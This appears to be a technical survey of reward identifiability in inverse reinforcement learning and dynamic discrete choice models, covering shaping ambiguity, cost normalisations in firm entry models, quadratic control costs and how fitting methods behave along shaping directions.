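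Aguirregabiria and Suzuki derive the two combinations of costs that firms' choices determine. One is EC − SV, the part of the entry cost that a firm never recovers. The other is FC + EC − γE[SV'], the cost of opening for a single year, where SV' is next year's scrap value. In the hotel example, these are 2 and 3.8 for any κ. An analyst who sets SV to zero therefore estimates an entry cost of 2, which is only the unrecoverable part of a cost of 10, and a fixed cost of 1.8, which includes 0.8 for the money tied up in the building.

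When the costs vary with market conditions z, such as the price of land, κ can be a different number for each z. The convention then turns the fixed cost into FC(z) + SV(z) − γE[SV(z')|z], which includes a forecast of how the scrap value will change. In a market with several firms, each firm's choices also depend on which rivals are active, and EC − SV must be the same whichever rivals are active. This restriction lets the analyst test the model, but Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that it does not separate the three costs.

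The analyst can also narrow the costs down with a weaker assumption than zero scrap value, namely that none of the three is negative. κ can then range from −10 to 8 around the true costs (1, 10, 8), so the fixed cost lies between 0 and 1.8, the entry cost between 2 and 20, and the scrap value between 0 and 18. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki recommend bounds of this kind where no better data exist.

### Which policy predictions survive

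Economists mostly estimate these costs to predict how firms would respond to a policy, and some predictions are the same for every κ. Suppose the government pays 1 to every firm that opens. The true costs (1, 10, 8) become (1, 9, 8), and the estimated costs (1.8, 2, 0) become (1.8, 1, 0). The two sets still differ by the shaping term with κ = 8, so they predict the same behaviour. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove this for any policy that adds a known amount to the variable profit, the fixed cost, the entry cost or the scrap value.

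If the government pays 10% of the entry cost, the subsidy is 1 under the true costs but 0.2 under the estimated ones. The next table shows the predicted effect when an operating hotel earns a variable profit of 2 a year and the chain is soft-optimal with β = 1. Before the subsidy, all four sets of costs predict that a chain outside the town opens with probability 30.4% and that an incumbent keeps operating with probability 76.3%.

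| Costs | (FC, EC, SV) | Entry cost after a 10% cut | Outsider opens | Incumbent keeps operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | (1, 10, 8) | 9 | 42.4% | 66.6% |
| Scrap value set to 0 | (1.8, 2, 0) | 1.8 | 32.7% | 74.6% |
| Fixed cost set to 0 | (0, 20, 18) | 18 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Entry cost set to 0 | (2, 0, −2) | 0 | 30.4% | 76.3% |

Setting the scrap value to zero misses most of the effect, while setting the fixed cost to zero roughly doubles it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same exaggeration in a simulated market. With the fixed cost at zero, the estimated entry cost and scrap value are both too high, and the model predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave under a proportional subsidy. They also warn that setting the scrap value to zero can give the effect the wrong sign. For example, if the true scrap value were 11, the estimated entry cost would be −1. A 10%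 cut would change it to −0.9, making entry less attractive in the model, although the true policy makes it more attractive.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues extend the analysis to almost any change in the model. Removing an option, for example by banning new hotels, gives a prediction that does not depend on κ, because the remaining payoffs still differ by the same shaping term. The prediction generally does depend on κ when one group of firms is given another group's costs. Suppose the true entry cost and scrap value are 10 and 8 in one town and 5 and 3 in a second. The estimated entry cost is 2 in both, so the model predicts no change if the second town is given the first town's entry cost. But the part of the entry cost that firms there cannot recover would rise from 2 to 7.

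A set of costs can predict behaviour correctly and still give a wrong estimate of welfare, meaning the gain or loss in the firms' value. Consider a tax that takes half of every payoff, including scrap values, and refunds half of every cost. Half a shaping term is still a shaping term, so all the cost sets predict the same choices under the tax. But an incumbent's potential falls from 8 to 4, so the estimated costs (1.8, 2, 0) understate each incumbent's loss by 4.

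### Changes in the market's dynamics

If the three costs are constants, the shaping term is γκs' − κs whatever happens to demand, so the true and the estimated costs give the same predictions of what firms would do if demand became more volatile or grew faster. The predictions differ if the scrap value depends on a market condition whose behaviour changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the literature. Predictions under new transition probabilities are generally not determined when payoffs can take any form, but in most published examples they are determined under the assumed parametric forms, and so are only as reliable as those forms.

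Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show how badly the convention can distort estimates, using a simulated retail industry in which firms must own land. At a land price p, opening costs 6.5 + p, operating costs 0.1 + 0.03p a year, and a closing firm recovers a scrap value of 0.9 + 0.96p. Two groups of towns have these same costs, but land prices average 10 in one group and 9 in the other. With the scrap value set to zero and γ = 0.95, the estimated entry cost is 5.6 + 0.04p, which hardly depends on the land price. The estimated operating cost in the expensive towns is −0.767 + 0.1692p, which rises with the land price more than five times as fast as the true cost. The estimate for the cheap towns has a different constant, about −0.68, only because the estimates include forecasts of land prices, which differ between the two groups.

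They then ask how firms in the expensive towns would behave if land prices there followed the cheaper pattern. A given land price would be more likely to fall, so outsiders would wait for cheaper land and incumbents would sell sooner. The true probabilities of opening and staying therefore both go down at every land price, but the estimated model predicts that both go up. At a land price of 10, it predicts that the probability of opening rises from 5.3% to 7.3%. In the model, an outsider has almost no reason to wait for cheaper land, because its entry cost barely depends on the price, and cheaper land lowers its fixed cost, which the model overestimates.

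Setting the scrap value to zero biases the predicted effect of changing a variable only if the true scrap value depends on that variable. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki apply this to a study by Das and co-authors of how a 20% devaluation would affect firms' decisions to export. Setting the scrap value to zero does not bias that prediction if a departing firm sells only domestic assets. If the firm also owns a foreign subsidiary, the exchange rate changes its scrap value and the prediction is biased. Changing the discount factor γ causes a similar problem, because the yearly rent (1−γ)κ that makes the two sets of costs equivalent depends on γ.

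### Evidence from resale prices

Observed choices do not determine the value of being an incumbent, but the price paid for a whole firm roughly measures it. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives one reward for each possible value function, so observing the value function identifies the reward. Kalouptsidi used prices in this way in an earlier study of shipping, where prices of new ships and demolition prices are public, and found that scrap values vary dramatically with market conditions. This is evidence against setting scrap values to zero or any other constant, at least in shipping.

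Kalouptsidi and colleagues do the same for American farmland. A field's owner decides each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model by Scott set some of the switching costs to zero, for lack of guidance about their size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add resale prices of land as a measure of the owners' value functions, estimate the switching costs without that restriction, and reject it. Their test in turn assumes that land prices reflect what a field is worth to its owner.

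They then compare two predictions from the restricted and unrestricted models, using the same data set. Both models predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertiliser.

### Quadratic costs in linear control

Cao and colleagues trace an earlier, engineering version of the question to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, which raised the possibility of recovering the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the behaviour of an optimal controller.

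In the standard problem, the state x is a list of numbers, such as an object's position and velocity, and the action a is one or more inputs, such as a force. The next state is x' = Ax + Ba, where A and B are known matrices. Each step costs xᵀQx + aᵀRa, and the reward is minus the cost. The symmetric matrix Q penalises states away from the target at zero, and R penalises effort. The features are squares and products of the state variables and, separately, of the inputs, with no products of a state variable and an input. The weights are the entries of Q and R.

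Take the potential Φ(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix (and not the matrix of transition probabilities in the rank test). Substituting x' = Ax + Ba gives the shaping term

γ(Ax + Ba)ᵀP(Ax + Ba) − xᵀPx = xᵀ(γAᵀPA − P)x + 2γxᵀAᵀPBa + γaᵀBᵀPBa.

The features can represent this only if the middle term vanishes for every x and a, which requires AᵀPB = 0. If A is invertible, that is the same as PB = 0. The last term then vanishes as well, so R stays as it was, and the cost matrix Q becomes

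Q + P − γAᵀPA.

Conversely, any non-zero symmetric P with PB = 0 gives a shaping term that the features can represent. The term is zero, and so changes no weight, only if P = γAᵀPA, which requires a part of the state that the action can never influence and that grows by a factor of 1/√γ or more per step. Non-quadratic potentials give no further such terms, because two quadratic rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have quadratic value functions, whose difference is the potential. Random disturbances that do not depend on x or a add only a constant to the expected shaping term, and adding a constant to the potential cancels it.

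The condition PB = 0 holds for some non-zero P whenever there are fewer independent inputs than state variables. If there are k fewer, the number of independent choices for P is k(k+1)/2. Mechanical systems typically have fewer inputs than state variables because each force or torque controls both a position and a velocity. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and seven torques, so k is 7 in a linear model of the arm. Q then has 105 independent entries and 28 independent shaping directions.

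### Position and velocity

Consider an object on a line with position p and velocity v. At each step, the position increases by v and the velocity increases by the force a:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = (0, 1)ᵀ.

PB is the second column of P, so P must be zero except in its top left entry, and the potential is a multiple of p². Choose P = diag(0.1, 0) and γ = 0.9. Then AᵀPA has 0.1 in all four entries, and Q = I, which penalises position and velocity equally, becomes

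[[1.01, −0.09], [−0.09, 0.91]].

An optimal controller behaves identically under both matrices. Let xᵀSx be the lowest expected discounted cost from state x, leaving out any constant. The best action is a = −Kx, with K = γ(R + γBᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA. Under the new cost, S becomes S + P. Since PB = 0, P drops out of both BᵀSB and BᵀSA, so K does not change. A soft-optimal controller adds Gaussian noise to this action, and the size of the noise does not change either because it depends only on R + γBᵀSB.

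Larger potentials change the weights much more. With P = diag(q, 0), the new matrix is [[1 + 0.1q, −0.9q], [−0.9q, 1 − 0.9q]]. Engineers normally require that no state has a negative cost, which limits q to between about −1.59 and 0.70. Within that range, the ratio of the velocity weight to the position weight varies between about 0.35 and 2.9.

If the analyst allows only a diagonal Q, with one weight for squared position and one for squared velocity, the ambiguity disappears, because the new off-diagonal entry, −0.9q, is zero only if q is zero. Counting parameters gives the same result. The soft-optimal policy determines three numbers, two in K and one for the size of the noise. A full Q and R have four weights between them, and a diagonal Q leaves three. A controller without noise reveals only K, so it determines even the diagonal weights only up to a common scale. If the analyst instead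 adds the products of force with position and with velocity to the full Q and R, there are six weights. Every symmetric P then gives a shaping term, so the number of shaping directions rises to three.

Whether restricting Q to be diagonal rules out shaping depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the analyst describes the object by its current position p and next position p + v, and penalises the square of each. The shaping term for Φ = κp² is γκ(p + v)² − κp², a combination of those two squares. With γ = 0.9, the weights (1, 1) and (1 + κ, 1 − 0.9κ) therefore explain the same behaviour, although Q is diagonal in both. For κ = 0.1, the second pair is (1.1, 0.91). Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it should be based on knowledge of the agent.

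The requirement that A be invertible matters too. If x' = a, so that the next state is the action, A is zero and the middle term vanishes for any P. The potential κx² then changes the weights (Q, R) to (Q + κ, R − γκ). The same applies to the hotel chain, since this year's decision to operate is next year's state.

### A growth condition for unbounded potentials

The shaping theorem needs the leftover term γ^T Φ(x_T) to shrink to zero as T grows. A bounded Φ guarantees this, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states its version of the invariance for bounded potentials only. A quadratic potential has no upper limit. It needs the extra condition that

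γ^T E[x_TᵀPx_T] → 0 as T grows

under every policy that the analyst compares. It is enough that the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step, which is about 1.054 for γ = 0.9. An object that drifts at constant velocity passes easily, because its squared position grows only as T² while 0.9^T shrinks geometrically.

If an agent doubles its distance from the origin at every step, the remainder grows by a factor of 0.9·4 = 3.6 each time. Suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, so all policies tie, and the analyst adds the shaping term for Φ = x². A policy that stays near the origin then gets a total of −x₀², while the total for the doubling policy grows without limit, so the added term has created a preference between them.

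The condition usually holds in ordinary control problems. If Q gives a positive cost to every state except zero, any policy with a finite expected cost must have γ^T E[x_TᵀQx_T] shrinking to zero, and the potential shrinks with it. If the shaped matrix also has this property, a policy with infinite cost under one matrix has infinite cost under the other, and both matrices rank policies the same way. The matrices in the position and velocity example have this property for every q strictly inside the range above. The condition needs checking when Q ignores part of the state, because a finite cost then doesn't prevent that part from growing too fast for the condition to hold.

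### The one-dimensional results of Cao and colleagues

Cao and colleagues fully work out the case of one state variable and one action. The next state is s' = μ̄ + μ_s s + μ_a a plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation may depend linearly on s and a. The reward can be any quadratic function of s and a, including linear terms and the product sa. A soft-optimal agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean k₁s + k₂ and constant variance.

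The rewards that fit such a policy form a family with two free numbers, apart from the constant. These are the coefficients of s² and s in the potential. If the noise does not depend on s or a, and μ̄ is zero, the potential s² shifts the weights on (s², sa, a²) by

(γμ_s² − 1, 2γμ_sμ_a, γμ_a²),

and the potential s shifts the weights on (s, a) by (γμ_s − 1, γμ_a). The paper's theorem prints γμ_s + 1 in the last expression, but its own derivation gives the minus sign. With μ_s = μ_a = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two directions are (−0.1, 1.8, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.9). The second is the direction found earlier for position and commanded move in a corridor without walls, which confirms the sign. The first implies, for example, that the rewards −s² − a² and −1.05s² + 0.9sa − 0.55a² produce the same policy.

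Restricting the reward to a quadratic therefore reduces the ambiguity from one free number per state to two in total. Leaving out the product sa would fix the coefficient of s² in the potential, as long as μ_s and μ_a are both non-zero. This agrees with the condition PB = 0, which forces P to be zero when P is a single number and B is non-zero. The potential s would still shift the weights if the features include both s and a, but leaving out either feature would fix its coefficient too.

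Two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors each give their own family of rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the two families share only one reward, up to a constant, when neither direction for one agent is parallel to the corresponding direction for the other. In this setting, different discount factors alone are enough if the action shifts the average next state. A later section covers the less simple case of more states and general rewards.

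They also find when a reward that ignores the action can explain the agent. This requires

k₁ = −(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a)/(μ_a² + σ_a²),

where σ_s and σ_a measure how much the noise depends on s and a, and the reward is then unique up to a constant. With μ_s = μ_a = 1 and constant noise, k₁ is −1, so the average action cancels the current state completely and takes the agent to the same target from everywhere. An agent that pays nothing for effort has no reason to approach its target gradually. If the demonstrations show a gradual approach, with k₁ at −0.5 for instance, no quadratic reward of the state alone fits them.

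## What fitting methods do when the weights can shift by a shaping term

Fitting software returns a weight vector whether or not it fits the demonstrations better than the others on the line w + cu. Which one it returns depends on the objective, the starting point, any penalty on large weights, and where the log stops.

### The total along a shaping direction

The telescoping sum behind the shaping theorem also applies to feature expectations. If u·f is the shaping term for Φ, then

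u·μ(π) = −E[Φ(s₀)]

for every policy π, as long as γ^T E[Φ(s_T)] vanishes when T grows. For the vacuum cleaner, u is (−1, 9, −9) and the robot starts on the dock, where the potential is 0. If it leaves at once and stays out, μ = (9, 1, 0) and the sum is −9 + 9 = 0. If it leaves, comes straight back and then stays on the dock, μ = (0.9, 1, 0.9) and the sum is −0.9 + 9 − 8.1 = 0.

Many IRL methods fit the weights by matching feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the standard method as follows. Among all policies whose feature expectation equals the demonstrator's, μ_D, look for the one with the highest entropy. Each feature contributes one constraint, and its weight is the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint, which measures how strongly the constraint binds. The algorithm computes the soft-optimal policy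 π_w for the current weights, moves the weights by a small multiple of

μ_D − μ(π_w),

and repeats. A feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model does gets a higher weight.

Along u, both terms equal −E[Φ(s₀)], so they cancel and the update has no component in that direction. The constraint along u is redundant because every policy satisfies it, and its multiplier can take any value.

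### A flat likelihood

The analyst can instead choose the weights that make the logged actions most probable. Since w and w + cu give every action the same probability, the likelihood is constant along u, however long the log is.

The gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the weights is β times the stripped features C(f)(s,a) from the earlier section, with the current soft-optimal policy as the reference. Since C removes shaping terms, this gradient has no component along u for any logged action. The information matrix averages the outer products of these gradients, so it is singular. Standard errors come from its inverse, and software that tries to compute that inverse should fail, which at least alerts the analyst. Software that uses a pseudo-inverse in effect reports zero variance along u, so the ambiguous weights look precisely estimated.

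Cao and colleagues show that the problem occurs even without sampling error. They generated a random environment with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and gave the fitting procedure the exact policy and dynamics. The learned reward produced a policy close to the true one but did not match the true reward.

### Where the fit stops

Since the gradient is perpendicular to u at every point, gradient ascent on the likelihood never changes u·w. Starting from zero, it ends at the shortest weight vector on the line. In the corridor, the fitted weights on position and progress approach (0.99, 0.11), which looks like a preference for position, whether the agent's true weights are (1, 0) or (0, 9).

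The shortest weight vector depends on the units of the features. If the analyst divides position by 4, so that it runs from 0 to 1, the same procedure puts over ten times as much weight on progress. The table gives the weights each procedure approaches with unlimited data, converted back to units of squares. It omits effort because the weight on effort is the same everywhere on the line.

| Fitting procedure | Weight on position | Weight on progress |
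|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from zero | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| The same, with position divided by 4 | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| Weak penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with progress in tenths of a square | 0 | 9 |

A weak penalty on the squared weights gives the same result as starting from zero. Without a penalty, a run started from random weights keeps its initial value of u·w, so repeated runs end at different weights with the same likelihood. Comparing runs is therefore a simple check for shaping directions, although redundant features also cause these differences. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, such as Adam, can move the weights along u even though this does not change the likelihood.

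Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier paper, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports an experiment on the choice of penalty. The expert maximises a reward under constraints, and the fit restricts the size of the weights. They ran the experiment 10 times with each of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps, and measured the reward error ignoring constant shifts. The policy error fell towards zero as the number of trajectories grew when the model included the constraints, but stayed quite large when it didn't. In both cases, the recovered reward was much closer to the expert's when the fit limited the sum of absolute weights, which they attribute to the sparsity that this limit encourages. Sparsity can't determine the weights in the corridor, because both (1, 0) and (0, 9) are sparse.

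The safest option may be to return no weights. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm for linear rewards computes weights by least squares only if its matrix has full column rank, and otherwise reports that the reward is not identifiable.

### Bayesian fits

Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. As Gleave and Toyer note, it gives some probability to every reward that fits the demonstrations and that the prior allows. The weights can be written as w = v + cu, where v is perpendicular to u. The likelihood depends only on v, so the posterior distribution of c given v is the same as its prior distribution given v.

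The ambiguity can still be hard to see in the posterior for each weight. Suppose the analyst gives the position and progress weights independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data from the corridor, the posterior for the progress weight is 0.11 ± 0.99, almost as wide as its prior. The posterior for the position weight is 0.99 ± 0.11, which looks precise, but the precision comes from the prior on progress. If the analyst widens that prior to a standard deviation of 10, the same data give 0.45 ± 0.74 for position and 5.0 ± 6.7 for progress.

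### Logs that stop early

The cancellation along u requires complete trajectories. In practice, a log stops after some number of steps T, while the model often assumes that the task goes on forever. The logged shaping terms then add up to −Φ(s₀) + γ^T Φ(s_T), and the model's add up to −Φ(s₀). Feature matching maximises the dual objective

w·μ_D − E[V_w(s₀)],

where V_w is the soft value function. Moving along u therefore changes the objective at the constant rate γ^T E[Φ(s_T)].

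In the corridor, Φ is the position. With γ = 0.9, a log that stops after 20 steps, and every run ending on square 4, the slope is 0.9²⁰ · 4, or about 0.49, at every weight vector. The objective therefore has no maximum, and the weights drift without limit. After 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the drift has added about 53 to the progress weight and subtracted about 5.9 from the position weight, without changing the predicted behaviour.

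The drift happens because every policy has the same feature total along u, and the truncated log has a different one. No policy can match the log, so the multiplier on that constraint grows forever. The simplest case is a feature that equals 1 on every step. A policy that runs forever collects a discounted total of 10, while a 20-step log contains only 8.8. The algorithm keeps lowering the feature's weight to close the gap, but the gap stays the same because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

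A penalty of (λ/2)|w|² stops the drift at u·w = 0.49/λ. With λ = 0.01, that is exactly as far as the 1,000 updates went, and with λ = 0.001 it is ten times farther. In this case, the strength of the penalty determines how much the agent appears to care about progress.

On the same log, the action likelihood stays flat along u because it is computed from action probabilities at each state and uses no feature total over the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer prove that this likelihood and the dual objective have the same gradient when the model's horizon matches the log's and the demonstrations follow the dynamics on average. When the model has an infinite horizon but the log stops at T, the same derivation leaves a difference of γ^T E[V_w(s_T)] between the two objectives. Adding this term to the dual objective removes the drift, because V_w(s_T) falls by Φ(s_T) for each unit of movement along u.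 To do this, the analyst runs the current policy onwards from the last logged state and adds the features it collects to the log's total. This also corrects the bias that truncation causes in the identified part of the weights. Giving the model a horizon of T is appropriate only if the demonstrator knew when the task would end, which a later section covers.

Random transitions can cause a smaller drift even in complete logs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, for finite-horizon tasks, that the dual objective and the likelihood agree on any sample if transitions are deterministic, but differ on a finite sample if transitions are random. The difference comes from how much better or worse each next state was than expected. For an agent that tries to move at every step in the corridor without walls, where commands succeed 80% of the time, this random variation gives the dual objective a typical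 slope along u of about 0.08 in either direction in 100 complete runs. The slope shrinks with more runs but is almost never exactly zero. If the analyst records actual progress instead of commanded moves, the logged terms telescope exactly and the random variation has no effect. The start states in the model must also match those in the log, or their difference in average potential adds another slope.

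Maximising the likelihood also has a drawback, because the problem is generally not convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the dual problem is convex, so an analyst may prefer the dual objective and remove the shaping directions from the features before fitting.

### Episodes that end

Suppose a task ends when the agent reaches an exit. One feature is 1 on every step, and the other is 1 only on the step that reaches the exit. Let Φ be 1 before the end and 0 after it. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is −0.1 on an ordinary step and −1 on the exit step, so u = (−0.1, −0.9). Subtracting u from the weights (−0.1, 0) gives (0, 0.9), so a penalty of 0.1 per step is equivalent to a bonus of 0.9 for leaving. Over N steps, the discounted total is 0.9^N − 1 with the penalty and 0.9^N with the bonus.

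Adding a constant to the reward does not change the best behavior in endless tasks, but here an extra 0.1 on every step is equivalent to a penalty of 0.9 for leaving, and can make an agent stay away from the exit for good. If an analyst leaves out the per-step feature, assuming that constants don't matter, the remaining features can represent an agent in a hurry only if they include an exit feature. With both features, demonstrations fix only the exit weight minus nine times the per-step weight.

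Complete episodes cause no drift, because the potential is zero at the end. But simulators often stop a run at a time limit before the agent reaches the exit. Such a run has a potential of 1 at its last step and adds γ^T to the slope along u, so the log should record which runs reached the exit.

Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as a reward. The level of this reward can bias how long episodes last. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) finds that always-positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode, and always-negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early. Rewards that can take either sign avoid both biases.

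*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses the same problem by learning a reward for the state after the end, instead of treating it as zero. If that reward is r_end on every later step, the final step's return gains γr_end/(1 − γ). For r_end = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.9, the same exit bonus as above. In the paper's experiments, computing the gain directly from the formula was much less stable than learning it step by step. Because the reward after the end is no longer fixed at zero, the potential there doesn't have to be zero either, so adding the same constant to every step, before and after the end, is a shaping term again.

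### Fixing the reward of an anchor action

A normalisation is a rule that picks one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. The most common rule fixes the reward of a reference action in each state, as the zero scrap value does in the hotel example. This action, also called the anchor action, is often to do nothing.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the anchor's true reward is known in every state. It adds that any anchor and any value for it are justified if the aim is only to find some reward compatible with the observed policy. An analyst who invents the anchor's value can still predict behaviour in the same environment, but has no basis for interpreting the fitted reward as the agent's preferences.

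In the corridor, suppose the anchor is staying put, and the analyst sets its reward to zero on every square. The only reward that fits is then 9(x' − x) minus the cost of effort, even if the agent's true weights are (1, 0). If the analyst instead sets the reward for staying on square x to x, the fit returns a weight of 1 on position and 0 on progress. Both fitted rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly.

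Fixing the reward for one action in every state can be too strict when the reward is linear in a few features. If the analyst requires a reward of zero for moving right from every square, including the last, no weights on the corridor's line meet this requirement. When there is only one shaping direction, a single condition, such as a weight of zero on progress, is enough to determine the weights. The condition must involve a feature whose weight changes along that direction, so fixing the weight on effort would not help.

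### Classification and regression

GenPQR, van der Laan et al.'s method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, allows a more general rule. The analyst chooses a reference policy ρ and a function g, and requires the average reward under ρ in each state s to equal g(s). An anchor action is the special case in which ρ always picks that action. Averaging over all actions avoids relying on an action that is rare in the log.

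The method starts by training a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). With β = 1, this estimate is already a reward that explains the behaviour, the one with v = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues. The method then finds the function Q that satisfies

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')],

where the next action a' comes from ρ. One way to solve this is to guess Q, compute the right-hand side on the logged transitions, fit a regression to the result, and repeat. Finally, the method subtracts the average of Q under ρ in each state and adds g(s). This is the stripping calculation from the earlier section, applied to log π − g with ρ as the reference policy.

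The analyst must know the discount factor and assume that the agent is soft-optimal. The log must also cover every action and the states that ρ would visit. Even with perfect coverage, the paper's bound allows errors in the log-probabilities to grow by a factor of 10 in the computed reward when γ = 0.9. The log-probabilities are hardest to estimate for actions that the agent almost never takes.

The output is a reward for each state and action, and the analyst must still regress it on the features to get weights. In the corridor, if staying is assigned zero reward, that regression gives a weight of 9 on progress and 0 on position. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives confidence intervals for quantities that include coefficients of a normalised reward. With enough data, such an interval around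 9 becomes very narrow whether the agent cares about progress or position, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the normalisation is false.

An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can skip the normalisation and use log π from the classifier as the reward, because shaping does not change the differences in return between policies.

The choice of normalisation matters when a reward is used in a different environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards learned in one setting, such as a test track, and used in another, such as city streets. It compares estimating the reward first and then planning with it against solving both problems together. Solving them together makes the estimated values less sensitive to errors from the first setting, but with unlimited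 data both approaches give the same answer for a given normalisation. If the analyst has set the anchor's reward wrongly, both can converge to the same wrong policy.

### Reward error when the policy error is fixed

A good estimate of the policy does not guarantee a good estimate of the reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the reward error in terms of the policy error, but the bound is only guaranteed to hold for at least one reward that fits the estimated policy, and a method may return a different one.

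*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with an earlier anchor-action method, *Deep PQR* (2020), in a simulation. Both methods received the same estimated policy, so any difference in reward error came from how they turned that policy into a reward. The table shows the mean squared error of the reward over 100 random seeds.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions in the log | Error, Deep PQR | Error, GenPQR |
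|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Deep PQR learns one of its main quantities only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action, so it is least accurate when those transitions are scarce. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions instead of 5, its error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations, as both methods assumed, so the errors do not include the effect of choosing a wrong anchor.

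The same paper also tests a normalisation estimated from data. In a setting with 20 actions, a separate data set recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but not the actions. If the same kind of agent produced both data sets, the average measured reward in each state is the g(s) that GenPQR needs, with the agent's own policy as ρ. With 100 extra trajectories, this version was about as accurate as one using a zero-reward anchor. With 5,000, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the anchor version, and was lower in all 100 paired runs.

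## Features of the state alone: when they fix the weights and when they do not

An analyst who does not want to invent a reward for an anchor action can restrict the features instead. A common choice is to use only features of the current state, so that the reward is w·f(s) and ignores the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell assumed this in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced the IRL problem. The restriction suits agents that care about where they are, not how they got there. It also removes many shaping terms, because most of them depend on the action through the next state. In the corridor, dropping progress and keeping position was enough to fix the weights. But some shaping terms depend on the state alone, so the restriction does not remove them.

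### The condition on the dynamics

Suppose two state-only rewards explain the same soft-optimal policy. Their difference is the expected shaping term of some potential,

γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s),

and it cannot depend on the action, because neither reward does. Since Φ(s) does not involve the action, E[Φ(s')|s,a] must be the same for every action in a given state. A constant potential always satisfies this condition and only shifts the level of the reward. A non-constant potential satisfies it only if it measures something about the next state that the current action cannot influence, at least on average.

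Cao and colleagues state the condition in matrix form, as their Corollary 3. Let T_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a, with one row per current state, and choose any reference action a₀. The surviving potentials are the solutions of

(T_a − T_a₀)Φ = 0 for every action a.

If some state-only reward fits the demonstrations, it is unique up to a constant exactly when the only solutions Φ are constant. The analyst can check this by stacking the matrices T_a − T_a₀ vertically and confirming that the result has rank |S| − 1. Any non-constant solution leaves the reward ambiguous by more than a constant, because its shaping term varies across states. The term is at most −(1−γ) max Φ where Φ is largest and at least −(1−γ) min Φ, which is larger, where Φ is smallest.

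The stripping calculation from the earlier section leads to the same condition. If the reference policy always takes a₀, a state feature f turns into

C(f)(s,a) = γ(E[V_f(s')|s,a] − E[V_f(s')|s,a₀]),

where V_f is the expected discounted total of the feature under the reference policy. This is zero everywhere exactly when no action changes the feature's expected future total. An agent's behaviour therefore carries no information about the weight on a feature whose total the agent cannot influence.

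### Linked states

When transitions are deterministic, each row of T_a − T_a₀ compares two next states, and the equation requires Φ to be equal on them. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Φ must be constant within each group of linked states but can differ freely between groups. If all the states belong to one group, Φ must be constant everywhere.

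Their Corollary 4 extends this to random outcomes. It requires every state to have as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Combinations of actions can then isolate each next state, as deterministic transitions would. Under either assumption, demonstrations fix a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The next section covers a similar condition in Adversarial IRL's theorem.

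When outcomes are random, linked states alone are not enough to fix the weights. Suppose an agent moves among three rooms and can always take either a door to room B or a lift that goes to A or C with equal probability. All three rooms are linked, but the potential Φ that equals 1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C has an expected next value of zero whichever option the agent takes. Its shaping term is therefore −Φ, a function of the room alone, and adding any multiple of this term to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The log shows how much the agent prefers B to an even gamble between A and C, but not how much it prefers A to C, because it never chooses between them. If every room also had a staircase to A, the agent would have three independent options for three next states, and the ambiguity would disappear.

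Even when outcomes are deterministic, forced alternation like that in the chessboard example leaves the reward ambiguous. In the version that Cao and colleagues describe, there are two separate groups of states, and the agent is in the second exactly when it was in the first one step earlier. Adding c to the reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ in the second does not change the optimal policy. This is shaping with a potential of c/γ on the second group and zero elsewhere.

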